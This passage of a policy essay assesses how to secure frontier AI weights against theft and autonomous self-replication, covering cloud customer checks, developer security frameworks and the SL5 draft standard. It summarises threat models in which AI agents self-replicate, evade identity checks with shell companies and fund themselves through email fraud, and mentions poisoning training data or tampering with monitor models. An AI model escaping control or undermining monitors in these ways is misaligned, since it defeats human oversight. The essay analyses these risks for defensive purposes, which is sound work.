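Repeated failures might matter more for a model trying to open a cloud account than for someone who can retry in private, because each one could alert the company. The model also has to get through every step. If there were four steps and it had a 50 percent chance at each, it would complete all four about one time in 16.

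The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The tests now included simple versions of the customer checks a model would have to pass to buy computing power. The institute still thought a model would have trouble completing several such steps in a row in the real world without someone noticing.

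A model can copy itself more easily if it already has the hardware. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave two open-weight models their own weights and a suitable computer. Meta's Llama made a working copy in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90 percent. These rates are high for fairly weak models, but neither model had to find or pay for a new computer, which is the step that customer verification is meant to block.

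All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that newer models would do considerably better at the technical steps, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could pass an identity check.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR thought AI agents could probably get around basic customer checks with shell companies, or avoid cloud companies by buying gaming GPUs. It found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they matched thousands or even millions of human workers. It estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5 percent of the market for a common email fraud against businesses.

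At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent about 4,600 chips for a year, enough to run roughly 88,000 agents at the base estimate or 880 at the heavier one. Renting that many chips would attract far more attention from cloud companies than renting 62, so the agents might do better to stay small. METR's account describes how such growth could happen without showing that it is likely. The agents would have to run a very successful criminal business while banks, police and cloud companies tried to stop them.

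Customer verification therefore seems useful against a model acting for itself, but perhaps not for long. A check that requires only documents and an email address will become easier for models to pass. One that requires a person to appear at a bank would be harder to pass, although the model could pay or trick someone into going.

### What the checks can still do

A state can run a stolen model in its own buildings, where no cloud company will check its identity and it can refuse inspections. Customer verification therefore does almost nothing to lower B for the Chinese government, which could find 10,000 chips at home. The checks can still make a larger program more expensive, because a state that can no longer rent chips abroad has to take more chips from its own companies.

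Other thieves have to deal with people who keep records. A shell company needs a registered owner and a way to pay, and investigators can trace both after an attack. The records won't stop that attack, but they might lead police to the gang, which could deter some criminals and prevent later attacks.

Cloud companies can also shut a customer down, which matters more the longer the thief needs the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company has a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a thief and closing the account. A week-long hacking operation would escape notice about 98 percent of the time, but a year-long research program would escape only 28 percent of the time. A thief who was shut down would still have the weights and could start again elsewhere, but would lose time and perhaps some results. The thief's odds would be much worse if the developer found out about the theft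 and warned cloud companies.

Officials may take a year or more to act even when they suspect someone, and a thief could do a lot with a stolen research model in that time. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until November 23, 2026.

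| User | Customer verification | Site registration | Chip-location checks | Workload reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang renting a few dozen chips | Leaves a trail and may stop careless criminals | Little effect | No effect | Unlikely to notice |
| Company renting thousands of chips abroad | Probably stops one that wants to obey the law | Helps inspectors find the sites it uses | Catches chips that move to a banned country | Can spot a large training run, but not easily a stolen model |
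| Model acting for itself | An obstacle today, but a weakening one | Little effect unless it gathers a large cluster | No effect on rented chips | Unlikely to notice a small group of copies |
| State using its own data centers | No effect | No effect without its consent | Slows smuggling of new chips | No effect without its consent |

The Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Requiring every cloud company to identify all its customers would do more against gangs than lowering the American limit from 758 chips to 100, because a gang using 62 chips would still be under the lower limit. But the requirement would burden many honest customers, and a gang could still use a stolen account or its own hardware.

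## How strong the security should be, and when it is needed

Export controls can't keep China from running a stolen model, and cloud checks can't keep a gang from renting a few dozen chips, so a lot still depends on keeping thieves from getting the weights. Anthropic and Google both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but neither promises to reach it alone. Neither company asks for SL5 at any level of capability.

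SL4 looks too low for such a model. Serious AI research needs a great many chips, and a state that has them can probably also mount the kind of top-priority operation that RAND expects only SL5 to stop. But no developer can reach SL5 today. The group drafting a standard for it hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and AI may be doing most AI research before then.

### What the developers' policies ask for

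Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists the company's own plans next to its advice for the whole industry. The policy's lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic advises developers of such models to take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates.

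The next threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts who can design novel weapons. Anthropic suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for such a model. It also suggests SL4 for automated research, and only in that case says the protection should hold against users backed by top-tier states.

Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help with weapons. For automated research, it will pay for "moonshot" projects to find ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior. It doesn't commit itself to a RAND level. When Anthropic (2026) introduced this split in February, it explained that a single company might find it impossible to meet the strictest requirements, such as SL5.

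Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress and SL4 for one that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. For risks from weapons, hacking and large-scale manipulation, it recommends "SL2+", RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

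The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three main dangers, along with weapons and hacking. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in any of the three needs security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI put self-replication among its "research categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as risks that are poorly understood or hard to test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

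| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google's recommended level | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ | Security controls at High, response to Critical not specified |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate level | Same |
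| Hacking | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ | Same |
| Much faster AI research | Research into stronger security, logs of critical work | Roughly SL4, including against top states | SL3 | Same |
| Fully automated AI research | Same as for faster research | Same as for faster research | SL4 | Same |
| Escaping or undermining human control | Monitoring and public risk reports | Monitoring and internal restrictions, no RAND level | "Adequate" security, no RAND level | Self-replication under study |

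Google's reasons for ranking research above weapons fit the earlier formula. The people who would gain most from weapons advice have few resources and probably couldn't break into Google, so T is low for them. A model that automates research could quickly give someone with "adequate computational resources" much more powerful AI. Google therefore reasonably treats compute as a condition of the danger, but it doesn't say how much compute would be adequate.

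Google recommends only SL3 for the model that speeds up research because it expects the speedup to come from models combined with the company's own workflows. A thief who took the weights without the surrounding code would get less of that speedup.

None of the three companies sets a RAND level specifically for autonomous action. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but in October 2024 it reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had in mind called for ASL-3. Google thinks its SL2+ is enough for models that can hack, even though states might want to steal them, because defenders can use AI too and stronger security would slow innovation. That choice is defensible if SL2+ does stop gangs, since they would gain more than other thieves from running autonomous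 hackers on a few servers.

### Why SL4 may be too low

Anthropic's advice on automated research seems inconsistent. It calls for developers to show that theft won't make anyone, including teams backed by top states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is meant to stop only most standard operations by leading states, and China might well treat stealing an automated AI researcher as a top priority rather than a standard operation.

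Anthropic may have an answer elsewhere in the same advice, where it recommends security that matches the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats. If the United States and China both joined one, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. They haven't, so for now a developer has to plan for China attacking at full effort.

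The threshold is also a poor guide to how much a thief would gain. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

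In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. If a chip shortage would have halved that pace and AI doubles it back to normal, Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed on that test, because progress isn't accelerating. But a thief would still get a model that doubles the speed of research. The test may be a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but a developer deciding how well to guard its weights should ask how much the model would help somebody else.

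### If other developers don't follow

Google emphasizes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights over two years. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 10 percent, the overall chance falls only to 56 percent, and perhaps less far, because attackers can turn to the other two. If all three make the same cut, the overall chance falls to 27 percent.

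These invented numbers show why a company might not want to be the only one paying for strong security. They also show the danger in one of Google's exceptions, which lets Google accept a lower level than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had SL3 and all used this test, each could cite the other two companies' security and stay at SL3 indefinitely. Google also allows an exception when it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

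Anthropic has made two conditional promises about models past the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match them or delay. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which two or three companies are close together and none has strong security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such cases, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

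### What SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025, with about 100 people on its technical side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard, dated March 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with it, though not everyone named in it necessarily endorses all of it. According to the draft, a primary reason to want SL5 is that a company is approaching fully automated AI research.

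The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare and leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions. Its central idea is a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the only computers that can read the protected weights.

| Area | What the draft requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms based on the US standard for handling intelligence secrets, with double-door entrances and no wireless devices | A company can't easily convert an ordinary office or data center |
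| Chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, protection against physical tampering | Designers must add these before they send the chip's design to the factory |
| Network | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave | May rule out training one model across several sites |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, with repeat checks at least every 18 months | Companies can't search the records that a government can |
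| Incoming data | A separate holding area until the data passes screening | Nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned |

Chips illustrate these lead times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a recent generation, rely on the host computer's processor to help isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips don't plan for physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection in 2029 has to persuade Nvidia or another designer to add it while the design can still change. The developer could reduce its need for better chips by running only programs it has checked for ways to leak data, but that would complicate its engineers' work.

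The staffing rules may be even harder to follow. Everyone who uses the isolated network must work in a protected room. Only people with the highest level of vetting can enter the room without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. If a company applied these rules literally, every researcher on the network would need either that level of vetting or an escort. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading state, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get the government's help.

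### Letting the work out but not the weights

The outbound limit is the draft's most distinctive measure, because it is supposed to work even if nobody notices the thief. It relies on the weights being much larger than anything the company needs to send out of the enclave:

Time to steal = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit

Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 GB at one byte per parameter. Stealing it would take a year if outgoing data were limited to about 33 kilobytes per second. An agent writing 50 tokens per second produces roughly 200 bytes of text per second, so that limit would allow the output of about 165 agents.

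If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents ran in one enclave and sent all their text out of it, the enclave would need an outgoing connection of about 6 megabytes per second. A thief using the whole connection could take the weights in two days.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as removing a model's private reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or letting out only a short plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out. If only 1 percent of the text left the enclave, the connection could be a hundredth as fast, and a thief who used the whole connection would need about 200 days to steal the model. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to avoid slowing everyone else down, would need five and a half years, and the model would be very old by then.

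So the limit could work for a large research program, but only if the company redesigned the program around it. It would work better for larger models and worse if the thief could compress the weights before sending them.

### Will it be ready in time?

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself, which could mean 2027, counting from early 2026. If that happens in 2027 and companies are not ready for SL5 until 2029, they would have an automated researcher for about two years before they could protect it properly.

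Even the six months it takes a company to switch on SL5 could matter. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, they would grow 2.8-fold in that time. A company that waited until its model crossed the research threshold before switching on SL5 would have the protection in place too late.

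A developer might also not know that its model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic says some of its models have clearly approached its thresholds, but that it couldn't tell from its tests whether they had crossed them. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give earlier warning. A similar early trigger would make sense for security. Construction and chip orders would start years ahead, and the final switch to stronger security would happen well before anyone is certain that the model has crossed the threshold.

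One of OpenAI's models has already reached a threshold before the company's rules for it were ready. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for hacking, a level for which its 2025 framework had left the response largely open. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September in *Path to Astra*. It could pause a training run at short notice, but it couldn't have built a shielded data center in those few weeks.

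*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at broadly SL3 today, slightly higher than the earlier guess that most were finishing SL2. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. A setup mistake revealed Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, source code for Claude Code became public by accident, and outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. None of these was a theft of weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders and criminal groups, and a company that makes such mistakes may not reliably meet that standard.

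Anthropic has also adopted some stronger measures. It allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces that limit with network controls rather than the hardware SL4 calls for.

Official standards are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST held a workshop in July 2026 with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST took comments on its own draft guidance for AI data centers until late September. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A thief who gets a late checkpoint has most of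 what the finished weights would provide.

### What strict security costs

The most obvious objection to SL5 is that it would slow research down. Under the draft, researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. They have to test each program and have it signed before running it there. A researcher who today tries an idea, looks at the result and changes one line would need approval for each change.

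That would especially hurt some safety research. Researchers who study the inner workings of a model need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work under these rules. Researchers who test whether a new model deceives its users, or whether a second model can catch it cheating, usually want the newest model and the freedom to try many things, and some of them work outside the company. Strict security could therefore delay research into whether a model is safe to use. Developers could reduce the damage by running early tests on weaker models outside the enclaves, though a weaker model may not behave like the one they are worried about.

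A company that cares only about its lead should be wary of security that slows its research much. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival, a theft would wipe out the lead, and better security cuts the chance of theft over two years from 0.3 to 0.1. The better security saves an expected 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 months, of the lead. Working 5 percent more slowly for two years also loses 1.2 months. By this measure, the better security does more harm than good if it slows research by more than 5 percent.

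The calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do with the model, which is the main reason to want SL5. It also leaves out repeated theft. A thief who had found a way in might steal each new model as it appeared, and then the developer would never regain its lead. Nor does it cover a government requirement that every American developer reach SL5. In that case none of them would fall behind the others, though they might lose ground to China.

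Developers have already made large sacrifices for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. If all of OpenAI's research had that overhead, and progress rose with the square root of research effort, progress would be about a tenth slower. OpenAI acknowledged in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its new safety requirements slow its releases. It also now trains its leading models on clusters cut off from the internet, which many people might have thought too inconvenient a year earlier.

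OpenAI made that change after the Hugging Face attack to stop its models from getting out. The same barriers should also make it harder for an outsider to get the weights, but they do much less against a bribed employee or a tampered chip. OpenAI also still has to put a model on connected servers to sell access to it.

### If nothing stops a leading state

At one extreme, some of RAND's experts thought nothing could stop a leading state. If they are right, SL5 might lower T only from 0.3 to 0.25, and the money would be better spent on export controls or on ways to limit the damage. At the other extreme, some thought SL3 would stop anybody, in which case developers don't need to go beyond SL3. SL5 is a good investment only if the truth is somewhere in between, which is plausible but hard to check because states don't disclose their failed attempts.

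A state can also do serious damage without stealing the weights. It might corrupt a developer's training data so that the model behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase. Or it might tamper with the smaller model that checks an AI researcher's work for sabotage. A limit on outbound data doesn't help, because the attacker is sending data in, and developers can't block all incoming data because they need enormous amounts of it. Compute controls don't help either, because the damage happens on the developer's own chips.

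This is a serious gap in any plan that focuses on keeping weights secret. The SL5 draft tries to protect the integrity of models as well as their secrecy. It requires a holding area for incoming data, human review of anything suspicious, and testing and signing of all code that runs next to the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

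Still, a state that sabotages an American model may delay it or make it dangerous, but doesn't get an AI researcher of its own, as it could through theft. Many security measures, such as vetting staff and requiring two people for sensitive operations, make both sabotage and theft harder.

### Which thieves each level stops

Security that can't stop China may still stop many others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at SL3, each of two leading states has a 30 percent chance of stealing a model over two years, each of ten lesser groups has a 10 percent chance, and the attempts are independent. Suppose also that SL4 cuts the lesser groups' chance to 1 percent each and, pessimistically, makes no difference to the two states.

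| Over two years | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leading state steals it | 51% | 51% |
| At least one lesser group steals it | 65% | 10% |
| Anyone steals it | 83% | 56% |
| Average number of successful thieves | 1.6 | 0.7 |

SL4 more than halves the number of thieves and makes a larger share of them states. A state that steals a powerful model has good reason to guard it from terrorists and its own rivals, while a gang or a group of activists is more likely to sell or publish it.

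How much this helps depends on the capability. Autonomous hacking takes so few chips that nearly every thief in the table could use a stolen model for it, so stopping the less capable groups removes a lot of danger. SL4 would therefore be very useful for a model that is good at hacking, and even a reliable SL3 would improve on current security.

Most of the less capable groups have too few chips to get far with AI research, so stopping them mainly keeps them from selling the weights to someone with more. The most important thief to stop is a state with hundreds of thousands of chips, and in this example SL4 does not stop it. That is the best argument for SL5, and it depends on compute being a real barrier for everyone else. If a small gang could automate AI research on a few rented servers, many more thieves would be dangerous, and SL4 would remove a larger share of the risk.

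SL5 is worth its cost only for a model that such a state couldn't soon match or download, so the case for it is strongest for unreleased models.

### Unreleased models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers start by giving stronger protection to any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. At a minimum, this protection would stop the state-backed attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop. OpenAI already accepts part of this principle. Its 2025 framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

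A company first has to know which models it has. Besides the next flagship model, it may have versions without safeguards, which testers use to find out the model's full capabilities. A thief who took one of these would not have to remove the safeguards. The company may also have deliberately trained some models to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study how to catch them. Others may have extra hacking skills for use by trusted security firms.

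Companies may never formally test some of these versions, because they don't intend to release them. A policy that raises security only after a model crosses a tested threshold could therefore miss a company's most dangerous model. The post recommends that companies keep a list of all their internal models and use an automated process to decide which need full testing.

Starting with unreleased models also avoids some of the difficulty. The company doesn't have to connect them to millions of customers, so it can keep them on an isolated network. It can also learn how the rules affect people's work before applying them more widely. A version without safeguards that a dozen testers use would be a good place to begin. The main research model is worth far more to a thief, but the company would have to bring tens of thousands of agents and the people who supervise them onto the isolated network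 with it.
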